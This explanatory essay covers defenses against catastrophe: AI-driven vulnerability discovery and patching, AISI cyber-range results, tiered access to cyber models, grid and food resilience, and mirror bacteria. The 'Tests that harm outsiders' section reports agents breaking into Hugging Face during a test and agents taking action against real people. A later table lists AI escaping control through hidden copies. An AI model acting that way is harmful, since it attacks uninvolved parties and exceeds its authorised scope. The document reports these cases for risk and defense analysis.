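| Program | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, planted flaws (August 2025) | 54 of 63 | 43 |
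| AI Cyber Challenge final, real flaws | 18 | 11 patches written |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, serious flaws only (May 2026) | 6,202 estimated, 530 reported to maintainers | 75 |
| Anthropic's public ledger, all severities (November 2026) | 37,966, many unchecked | 217 |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic's scans, verified flaws (October 2026) | about 134,500 | over 9,300 patches |
| OpenAI's Codex Security (June 2026) | no total given | over 70,000 marked fixed by people, over 500,000 by software |

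Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports 9,300 patches. That is about 7 per cent of the verified flaws. OpenAI's much larger numbers come from a tool that developers run on their own code, and they may include many minor problems. In most cases, software judged that a flaw was gone.

Flaws seem to get fixed fastest when the organization that finds them also controls the code. Anthropic reported that businesses using one of its public models had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly, it said, because they were fixing their own software. Mozilla can send updates directly to Firefox users, but when a volunteer project's code is built into thousands of other products, each manufacturer must adopt the fix and pass it on to its customers.

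Installing fixes is the step where there is the least evidence that AI has helped. It may also be the most urgent, because attackers can learn of a flaw from its published fix. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

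### How quickly attack is improving

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models carry out cyberattacks in simulations. One measure is the longest task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

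The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of those, so AISI could no longer measure their limits with this test. AISI also limited each model's computing budget to keep results comparable. But the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single earlier model.

AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all attempts, including failed ones, compared with 16 for the next best model. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)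 announced results on a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, hardened | none |
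| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI and its partners had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, attempts on a thousand networks would cost $168,000.

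But the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and some standard protections were missing. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or get past a capable security team, but he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its findings a floor, since the models might do better with a larger budget or a human helper.

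Epoch AI summarizes a reasonable reply from skeptics, which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch didn't cause a catastrophe. VulnCheck reports that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. This is some evidence that finding more flaws doesn't quickly lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if attackers had the same models without safeguards, and victims may not have noticed every attack. The Jakarta Post also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

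### When both sides find everything

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model favors defense once both sides find nearly all the flaws in a system, but it assumes that the defender fixes whatever it finds. Consider again a system with ten flaws. Suppose that both sides find all ten, and that the defender succeeds in fixing each one with probability *f*, independently of the others. The attacker then has at least one usable flaw with probability

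1 − *f*^10

If the defender fixes 90 per cent of flaws, there is a 65 per cent chance that the attacker still has a way in. Fixing 99 per cent lowers that chance to 10 per cent, and fixing 99.9 per cent lowers it to 1 per cent. If the defender fixed only 68 per cent, the share of planted flaws that the contest systems patched, the chance would be about 98 per cent. A better scanner would not help here, because the defender already knows about every flaw.

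Delay matters as well as the share that defenders eventually fix. Suppose that flaws come to light at random times, that attackers learn of them when defenders do, and that each flaw stays open for the same period. The average number open at any moment is

open flaws = flaws found per year × years each stays open

and the chance that at least one is open is 1 − *e*^(−open flaws). The table gives this chance for two rates of discovery.

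| Time until users have installed the fix | 10 flaws found per year | 100 flaws found per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks | 62% | over 99.9% |
| One day | 2.7% | 24% |
| Six hours | 0.7% | 6.6% |

An organization that starts finding flaws ten times as fast, as several Glasswing partners did, has to repair them ten times as fast to keep its exposure the same. This reasoning supports Haigh's advice about hours and days, though it pessimistically assumes that attackers learn of every flaw immediately. Defenders with early access to a model may be the only ones who know about many flaws for a while.

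The burst of discoveries should also end eventually. A program has a limited number of old flaws, and once developers have fixed them, only new code adds more. If developers run the same scanners on new code before releasing it, many flaws will never reach users. Defenders therefore have good prospects in actively maintained software, if they can fix the backlog before attackers exploit it.

### Getting rid of flaws altogether

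**Memory-safe languages.** Many of the worst flaws in C programs let the program read or overwrite memory that it shouldn't touch. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, partly because their compilers reject code that could cause them. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent, after its developers began writing more of the new code in such languages, without having to rewrite all the old code. If a safer language ruled out seven of the ten flaws in the example, the attacker's chance would fall from 65 to 27 per cent, with the defender still fixing only 90 per cent of the rest. These languages don't prevent logic errors, such as forgetting to check whether a user may see a file.

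With formal verification, programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that code does what its specification requires. A team did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system, but proving about 9,000 lines of code took roughly 20 person-years. Verifying anything like the 54 million lines in DARPA's final has therefore been impractical. AI might change that by writing the proofs, which a simple program can check no matter who or what wrote them. Defenders wouldn't have to rely on the AI being right, as they do when it patches a bug. But a proof covers only what is in the specification, and people can leave things out.

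Automatic updates can cut the time between a patch's release and its installation from months to hours, but they also allow one faulty update to disable many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An attacker who takes over a supplier's update system could do more damage, since customers' machines accept what it sends. Suppliers can reduce the danger by updating a few machines at a time and watching for problems, though this leaves the others exposed a little longer.

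None of these helps much with old equipment. A hospital scanner or a factory controller may run for decades after its manufacturer stops issuing patches, and there may be nobody who can rewrite its software. Open-source code can also stay in use after its maintainers lose interest in it. If such equipment accounts for one flaw in ten, it alone could keep the defender at the 90 per cent in the example.

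Haigh advises organizations to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them, and to remove internet access from any others that don't need it. He also advises them to keep tested backups and to be able to isolate a compromised system while essential services continue. This is resilience in Wildavsky's sense, because it allows for some attackers getting in. It is most valuable where a break-in could cause physical damage, for instance to a power grid.

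AI companies have begun to help defend these systems. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) started a program that sends engineers and models to the people who defend power grids, water systems and transport. In the same announcement, it admitted that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Tests that harm outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test.

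AISI had a similar problem. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which agents used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Neither organization intended harm, so checking researchers' motives would not have prevented these incidents, but better isolation might have.

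### Which restrictions could go?

Early access gives defenders a head start only because everyone else has to wait. The programs therefore rely on a restriction, since using the strongest models for security work requires a license. Simon Willison, a developer who doesn't work for Anthropic, thought the original limits on Mythos were justified (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

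Since October, Anthropic has offered approved defenders three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of a test in which one model attempted 50 multistage cyber operations at different access levels.

| Access | Attempts that safeguards blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 | 0 |
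| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team, for authorized attacks on an organization's own systems | 0 | 34 |

A third level, Specialized, has the fewest blocks and covers systems such as power grids. OpenAI's Daybreak program has two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's specialized model completed 95 per cent of a set of advanced security requests at the higher level. Its general model completed 2 per cent at the lower level and 1.5 per cent with the usual safeguards. These company tests suggest that what an ordinary user can do now depends mostly on permission.

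Outsiders therefore depend on a few companies, and sometimes on a government, for access. Individual researchers can't join Anthropic's Red Team level, though OpenAI accepts approved individuals. Anthropic reviews every applicant for its Specialized level together with the US government, so an autonomous community that wanted to test its own power grid with the strongest model might need a foreign state's approval. This arrangement concentrates a good deal of power, which Buterin wanted protective technology to avoid.

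The companies have tried to widen access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power and water suppliers (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*). OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks and nonprofits. Subsidies help communities that couldn't otherwise afford to search their own software for flaws, though those communities still need permission.

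The necessity test suggests that the limits on any particular model should be temporary. Their purpose is to let defenders make repairs during the adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Once defenders have fixed or isolated nearly every flaw the model can find in important systems, keeping it from the public prevents little further harm. Defenders can partly check whether they have reached that point by running the model again. The share of flaws they have fixed is a much better guide to when to lift the limits than the number they have found. Given the open-source figures so far, it would be hard to justify lifting the limits on the strongest models yet.

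A general ban on studying software flaws is much harder to justify, even today. Defenders need the research, and under an existing, milder rule, researchers tell the maintainer about a flaw and then wait, usually 90 days, before publishing. Maintainers who face thousands of reports may need longer, but the rule doesn't stop anyone from doing the research.

Cyberdefense also weakens the case for watching everyone's computers. A community can patch its machines, disconnect old equipment and keep backups without knowing who might attack or what its neighbors are doing. It can also cut its connection to a neighbor whose computers have been hacked, though it would lose any services that neighbor provided.

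Rules that isolate dangerous tests would remain. A laboratory testing a new model may be working with abilities that outside defenders haven't had a chance to prepare for. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have used the model to search its own systems before the test began.

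## Can power, food and shelter be made to survive a catastrophe?

If every earlier defense fails, survivors will still need water, heat and food. How many live long enough to rebuild depends on how long their supplies last and how soon they can restore what they lost. Stronger power grids, emergency food and shelters all lower the last factor in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' product of probabilities, which for the proposal is the probability that a global catastrophe overwhelms recovery.

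Dangerous research could indirectly cause such a breakdown. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) lists events that might disable grids and industry across the world, including solar storms, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that too few people come to work. A virus or a hacking tool could escape from a single community.

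### How one failure spreads

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. The collapse took about 90 seconds and cut off 25,638 megawatts of demand in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. An expert panel found that many factors had combined to cause it, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Voltage rose quickly, and power stations disconnected one after another. Stations disconnect to avoid damage, but if one has been helping to hold the voltage down, losing it pushes the voltage higher for the rest.

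Trains, traffic lights and card payments stopped immediately. Beck Peccoz (2025) said in a talk to network engineers that mobile data lasted about two hours and phone calls about four, and that backup generators ran out of fuel because filling stations had closed and traffic jams held up the tanker trucks.

The core of the internet kept working during the blackout, although traffic at four large exchange points fell by 33 to 70 per cent. Hours later, the diesel generators at one data center began to fail. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* reports that this failure disrupted global internet routing more than the blackout had.

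Beck Peccoz lists the water supply among the services that never stopped, but Bluefield Research's *Spain's Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) describes interruptions and pressure losses in both cities and rural areas. Both accounts could be right about different places, since recovery depended on each utility's backup equipment.

Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout. Half came from hazards such as fires and carbon monoxide, as people improvised light, heat and power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared all deaths with the expected number. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. The Spanish excess was no longer detectable over the full week, perhaps because some very frail people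 had died a few days early.

Power returned within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and the weather was mild. But in Texas in February 2021, more than 4.5 million people lost power during a deep freeze, and at least 210 people died, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages* (2021). FERC, the US energy regulator, described one reason in *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). Many power stations burn natural gas, while the wells and plants that supply the gas run on electricity. A short outage can become a long one when neither system can restart without the other.

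Spain also used power from France and Morocco to restart its grid. In a worldwide blackout, no neighbor would have power to send. Operators would have to begin with the few plants that can start without outside power, such as some hydroelectric dams, and rebuild the grid from there.

### Hardening the grid

Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines, are the parts that take longest to replace. Each can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build them to order, so a replacement commonly takes more than a year. Spares could shorten an outage to the weeks needed to move and install them. Communities could share a stock of spares if their transformers were interchangeable. A shared stock would help less if a solar storm or coordinated attack damaged many transformers at once.

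A grid can also be designed to split into parts that keep running separately. A town with its own generators could then disconnect from a failing national grid, but it would have to match supply to demand second by second, which may mean switching off some customers. Most rooftop solar systems, though, shut down in a blackout unless they have a battery and equipment that lets them run without the grid.

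Generators are easier to add, and can be well worth the fuel. In Lebanon, where power cuts are chronic, most internet equipment relies on them. The Internet Society reports that one day without internet would cost the Lebanese economy as much as six months of diesel for the transmission stations. But generators only work while they have fuel. A hospital with three days of diesel on site would have had enough for the Iberian blackout, but would need a delivery halfway through a six-day outage.

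Manual controls protect against attacks on software. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. Utilities that remove manual controls to save money, or stop training people to use them, lose this option.

The simplest protection is to store things people can use without any network, such as water, medicine, cash and food. These supplies can help people get by during repairs but can't replace a system that never comes back.

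### Food after a lost harvest

David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce started catastrophe food research with *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014). Much of the work since has come from ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, where Denkenberger works. The main scenario it studies is a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for years. García Martínez and colleagues report that global production of staple crops could fall by up to 90 per cent in the worst year, while food stocks would last only about six months.

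Harvests would also fall if industry stopped, even with normal sunlight. Without fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, yields would drop by an estimated 35 per cent for rice, 37 per cent for wheat, 41 per cent for soybeans and 48 per cent for corn.

The quickest way to get more food is to stop using crops for animal feed and fuel. Animals eat 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take another 9 per cent. A chicken needs about 8 calories of feed for each calorie it provides, and cattle need more than 30. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that in a severe nuclear winter, diverting feed and biofuel crops to people, together with rationing, careful use of stocks and less waste, would raise the food supply from 15 per cent of need to 51 per cent. That would save an enormous number of people, but new sources of food would have to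 meet the remaining need, which is nearly half.

| Source | Estimated timing and scale | How far tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-tolerant crops moved to warmer regions | Could feed hundreds of millions in a severe nuclear winter | A growth-chamber experiment |
| Seaweed | Substantial production possible after about 6 months | Farms exist, but need a very large expansion |
| Simple plastic greenhouses | About 30% of world food needs after the first year | Widely used, but nobody has tested rapid mass construction |
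| Bacteria grown on natural gas | First supplies after about a year, and the world's protein needs in 2.5–4.5 years | Factories make animal feed this way |

Pham and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* that a mixture of such foods could keep people alive and meet nutritional guidelines. Cost may be a harder problem. *Methane Single Cell Protein* puts the retail price of the dried bacteria at $3 to $5 per kilogram. A person eating nothing else would need roughly half a kilogram a day, costing $1.50 to $2.50, which is more than the poorest people can spend on food.

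The crop estimates depend on models that nobody had checked against plants grown in such conditions until Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) did so in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*. They grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. All three gave usable yields in simulated tropical conditions, but in temperate conditions the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, which the models had not predicted. The results support the plan to move crops toward the tropics and suggest that estimates for colder regions may be too optimistic.

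Other ideas are at an earlier stage. *Yield and toxin analysis of leaf protein concentrate* reports that researchers extracted protein from the needles of common North American conifers, with yields of 1 to 7.5 per cent. They still have to measure how much of each toxin the product contains.

### Could a country live without farming?

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) considers an even more extreme case, in which every crop in the United States dies at once and nothing can grow outdoors again. The country gets no imports, but its people and industry are unharmed.

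US food stocks are lowest in September, just before the main harvest. If Americans ate 2,100 calories a day, wasted less, and used all edible crops as food, September stocks would last 21 to 22 months and December stocks almost 70 months.

The most promising replacement was again bacteria grown on natural gas. Feeding the country this way would take about 16 per cent of its gas production, 6 per cent of its electricity and more than 700 factories, and would cost around $530 billion in total, or 1.9 per cent of GDP. The time needed to build and start up the factories is a bigger problem than the money.

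| Time to bring a factory into full operation | First of its kind | After experience with an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal schedule | almost 50 months | about 42 months |
| Emergency schedule | 28.8 months | 22.4 months |

With fish and wood-derived sugar, the September stocks could last about 26 months. An emergency program drawing on earlier experience would then finish in time, while one starting from scratch would be almost three months late. One full-size factory costs about $753 million, so building it before a disaster looks like very good value.

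Richards doubts that builders could take every shortcut at 700 sites at once, which means even the emergency schedules may be too optimistic. The bacteria also lack some nutrients, so people would need supplements or other foods. The task would probably be harder for most other big countries, because their food stocks are much smaller than those of the United States.

### What rationing buys

A smaller example shows why the first months matter so much. The numbers are illustrative. A region has enough food in storage to feed everyone for 4 months and then loses 60 per cent of its harvest. If the remaining harvest comes in evenly and nothing spoils, the stores last for

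months of food in storage ÷ share of need that is missing = 4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.7 months

If rationing and diverted animal feed cut the gap to 25 per cent of need, food stocks equal to four months of need last 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16 months. Suppose the region can also start producing a new food, such as seaweed, that covers 10 per cent of need from the seventh month.

| Response | Stores last |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 months |
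| New food only | 6.8 months |
| Twice as much food stored beforehand | 13.3 months |
| Rationing and diverted feed | 16 months |
| Rationing, diverted feed and new food | about 23 months |

The new food adds only a few days on its own, because the stores are almost gone when it arrives. With rationing, it adds more than half a year. A government that delays rationing because it hopes for a technical solution may run out of time for it to work.

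Rationing and diverting animal feed to people help slightly more here than doubling the stores, and they cost almost nothing until the disaster. But they require people to accept rationing early, while the shops are still full, and farmers to slaughter animals they could have sold later. A community that didn't trust its neighbors to ration might hoard instead.

### Shelters and islands

Finland and Switzerland have built shelters for most of their residents that protect against bombs and chemical and biological agents. Snyder-Beattie estimates that they cover about 0.2 per cent of the world's population, for as long as the food inside lasts.

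Shelters are most useful against dangers that fade quickly. Radiation from nuclear fallout drops to about a hundredth of its initial level in two days, so a couple of weeks underground could save many lives. The effects of a failed harvest last much longer, and a shelter can protect people from them only if someone outside is producing food.

Whole islands may be better refuges because they have farms, industry and borders that are easy to close. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, catastrophic risk researchers based in New Zealand, compared island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

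Even New Zealand would have to prepare for a nuclear war. García Martínez and colleagues summarize Wilson, Payne and Boyd's finding that the country's current frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone afterward, but that planting more of them would be enough. New Zealand also imports fuel for its farm machinery, and might have to make its own from rapeseed. Wilson, Payne and Boyd's *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023) leaves to further research whether the country could also feed refugees.

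If a few million people in New Zealand could eventually rebuild civilization, a pandemic that killed nearly everyone else would count as survivable. Refuges are therefore worth having as insurance against extinction. But because refuges don't protect the people outside them, they give neighboring communities almost no reason to drop restrictions on dangerous research.

### Does complexity help or hurt recovery?

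David Manheim's "fragile world hypothesis" (2020) holds that technological progress may itself make civilization fragile. Economies come to depend on more and more connected systems, until a failure that an earlier society would have survived could cause a collapse. Manheim presented this as a kind of vulnerable world in Bostrom's sense, though it could collapse without anyone inventing a weapon or any other particular dangerous technology of the kind Bostrom's urn metaphor describes.

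Competition gives businesses a reason to make the problem worse. A company that keeps spare parts and a second supplier has higher costs than one that doesn't, and it may lose customers during the long periods when nothing goes wrong. Richards gives the example of food, where trade and just-in-time delivery have reduced countries' stocks.

Complex economies also offer grounds for hope, because they contain many people and machines that can switch to new tasks. Richards notes that a Ford car-parts plant made 50,000 ventilators within five months during the Covid pandemic. West Germany and Japan rebuilt quickly after the Second World War, although both had help from countries whose own industry was intact.

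Suppose a vaccine needs 200 components, as some Covid vaccines did, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being available in a crisis. The chance of having all of them is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. If each component has a second, independent supplier with the same odds, the chance rises to 98 per cent. Complex supply chains may therefore be fairly cheap to protect, unless a single event, such as a blackout, stops both suppliers.

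Manheim's hypothesis is most worrying for disasters that leave no functioning region to help the others. Richards found that without transport, mining, manufacturing and utilities, isolated groups would have far fewer and worse ways of producing food. The industrial food plan works only if industry survives, so any serious plan to prevent famine has to include keeping the grid running.

### Should each community provide for itself?

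Self-sufficiency appeals to autonomous communities because a town with its own food and power doesn't have to trust a neighbor's laboratory or ask the neighbor for help. Some evidence suggests it would also be safer. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) simulated crop failures in the main producing countries and found that a country's production per person and its reliance on imports were the factors most closely linked to how well its food supply held up. Larger reserves or redirected trade, each tried alone, helped only modestly.

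But a community that relies on its own fields is vulnerable when its harvest fails. Suppose ten communities each have a 1 in 10 chance per year of losing a whole harvest, independently of the others. If they don't share, they need ten stores, each holding one community's food for a year. Sharing cuts that to four, which would be enough in all but about one year in 600. In a nuclear winter, however, all ten would lose their harvests together, and the four stores would feed them for less than five months.

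Stockpiling food need not be expensive. At an assumed price of $250 per ton, enough wheat to feed one person for a year costs about $56. A community of 50,000 could buy a year's supply for $2.8 million, plus the cost of storing it and replacing old grain. It would pay about the same for respirators at today's price.

Producing everything locally is much harder. Richards calculated that growing the United States' food under lamps would take almost seven times the electricity the country now generates. One factory making food from natural gas could feed about 450,000 people by the same figures, so nine communities of 50,000 would have to share it. They would also need gas, steel and spare parts from elsewhere.

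Ukraine coped with the 2022 Russian invasion through a mixture of local and shared systems. *For the US and the free world, security demands a resilience-first approach* (Sizeland, 2025) describes how, after the invasion, residents of Kyiv's apartment buildings pooled food and the city adapted its public services app within 72 hours to show air-raid alerts and directions to shelters. The national government could keep working partly because it had already moved important data to servers run by Amazon and Microsoft. Weapons, medical care and satellite internet came from abroad.

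A similar division would probably suit autonomous communities. Each could keep several months of food, some local power and the ability to disconnect from a failing grid, while sharing spare transformers, factories and the means to restart the grid. The communities would give up some independence, because someone would have to decide which of them gets a spare transformer first.

Food trade would be the hardest thing to agree on. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that if international food trade stopped in a severe nuclear winter, famine would affect 32 to 85 per cent of the world's population, even with several of the new foods in production. A community with a surplus would be tempted to stop exporting grain just when others most needed it. To prevent this, the shared minimal framework might have to include a duty to keep selling food in a famine, which some communities could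 resent as much as a rule on research.

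## Where can resilience not replace prevention?

Respirators, spare transformers and food stores are useful only if a disaster leaves some defenders alive, gives them time to act, and eventually ends. Some disasters might not meet all three conditions. If no defense could make a spillover survivable, the proposal gives communities no reason to drop the restrictions that prevent it.

Bostrom's hypothesis about black balls in the urn does little to identify these dangers. But his article also sorts vulnerabilities by what leads people to cause the damage, and defenses work much better against some types than others.

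### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability, "easy nukes", is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want to devastate civilization can do it. Whether a technology qualifies depends on both ease and destructiveness. A hydrogen bomb that anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon would certainly qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, that might not, because Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. Whether a defense could close a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how the harm reaches people. A virus has to enter the body, so defenders can try to filter it out first, but they have no such option against an explosion.

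In **Type 2a, "safe first strike"**, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces that would survive a surprise attack, partly because nobody could find all their submarines. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then escape fairly unharmed, and each side would fear that the other was about to strike. Defense can help a great deal if it protects the ability to retaliate, since this removes the reward for striking first. But a state with enough hardened missile silos may also have enough missiles for a first strike of its own. And if deterrence failed, cities would be as exposed as before.

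In **Type 2b ("worse global warming")**, many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that the world warms by 15 or 20°C. He also imagines an action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilization if half the world takes it, and he suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income would tempt that many. Sea walls and hardier crops could delay the harm, but probably not with 15°C of warming. Cheap clean energy would do more. It would prevent the damage without restrictions, because people would no longer gain by causing it.

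In a **Type 0 ("surprising strangelets")** vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who use it devastate civilization by accident. Bostrom reserves this type for cases of bad luck, where people would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination because they believed the benefits would outweigh the harms. A defense could help only if the damage started small and spread slowly enough for someone to notice.

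### Five ways for a defense to fail

To defend against a release, people have to notice it, respond in time with working equipment, keep responding until the danger ends, and then repair the damage. A defense can fail at any of these steps.

1. The harm stays hidden until it is too late, as with an airborne virus that causes no symptoms for years.
2. The harm outruns the response. Defenders succeed only if

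   time to detect + time to respond < time until recovery becomes impossible

3. The harm destroys the means of defense, for example by killing the people who run the power stations.
4. The harm persists in the environment, so defenders can never stop.
5. The harm is irreversible, so even a successful defense leaves people permanently worse off.

Equipment that would protect people very well in a pandemic could be useless against a pathogen that never goes away, because small daily risks accumulate. Suppose a person's protection works on 99.9 per cent of days, and one failure means infection. The person has about a 90 per cent chance of staying well for 100 days, 69 per cent for a year, and less than 3 per cent for ten years. For a 90 per cent chance over ten years, the protection would have to fail on no more than about one day in 35,000.

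The dangers to worry about meet several conditions at once. Societies can survive a danger that meets only one. HIV, for example, went undetected for decades and still circulates, but it spreads slowly enough for societies to cope.

| | Stays hidden | Outruns the response | Destroys the means of defense | Persists | Is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria | Possibly | Possibly | Partly, by killing crops and workers | Probably | Yes |
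| Easy nukes | Until the explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes, as knowledge | Largely |
| Fatal physics experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No longer matters | Yes |
| AI beyond human control | Possibly | Disputed | Possibly | Possibly, as hidden copies | Disputed |

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth uses only one form of its main building blocks. DNA and RNA have right-handed nucleotides, and proteins have left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Its parts would fit one another as well as an ordinary bacterium's do, but they would fit badly with the molecules of every other living thing, as a left hand fits badly in a right glove.

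Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Chemists do make individual mirror molecules. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that these molecules appeal as drugs because the body's enzymes don't break them down quickly.

That same property would be alarming in something that could multiply. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 scientists had long hoped to make them, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious.

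Their argument begins with the immune system, which recognizes invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares an invader's proteins for display to immune cells, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria could enter the same way and then multiply with little resistance. They would not need to be specially adapted to a host, so one strain might infect people, other animals and plants.

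Outdoors, they might also escape their natural enemies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* describes a hypothetical leak in which a scientist carries the bacteria home and dies, but her cat has already taken some into the garden, where worms and insects spread them through the soil.

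Adamala and colleagues considered defenses against mirror bacteria, including mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. They expected these to protect some people and places, but thought that nobody could deploy them across the world's ecosystems fast enough to stop the spread. The technical report behind their article, quoted by Hanks, similarly concluded that releasing mirror viruses might shrink the bacterial population but would have little realistic prospect of averting the harm.

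The warning about mirror bacteria is uncertain because no one has been able to observe one, so the case rests on experiments with single molecules and on general biology. The bacteria might do worse than the warning suggests. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that they would start with fewer usable nutrients. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), some immune defenses depend less on handedness and might still respond, though it is uncertain whether the cells that swallow invaders could kill mirror bacteria. British government advisers, as reported in kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (in Russian), said that the reversed structure that hides a bacterium from the immune system could also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells.

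Others doubt that anyone will be able to make a mirror bacterium soon. In Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*, Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image systems, supported caution but did not think a complete mirror bacterium was possible in the foreseeable future. The Week's *Mirror bacteria could pose major health risks* includes the view that the risks are "very speculative" at such an early stage. Two of the scientists behind the warning estimated in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria are 10 to 30 years away.

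These doubts lower the estimated probability of a disaster but don't provide a defense against one. They would support dropping the restriction only if the research had large benefits. Adamala and colleagues found few, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without living mirror cells.

Snyder-Beattie's plan relies on both people wearing masks when they come into contact. Someone walking through contaminated dust would be protected only by their own mask, and Snyder-Beattie is less confident that this would be enough. Powered respirators filter much better, but they are expensive and need regular replacement parts. Respirators also don't prevent infection through broken skin, such as a cut on the hand.

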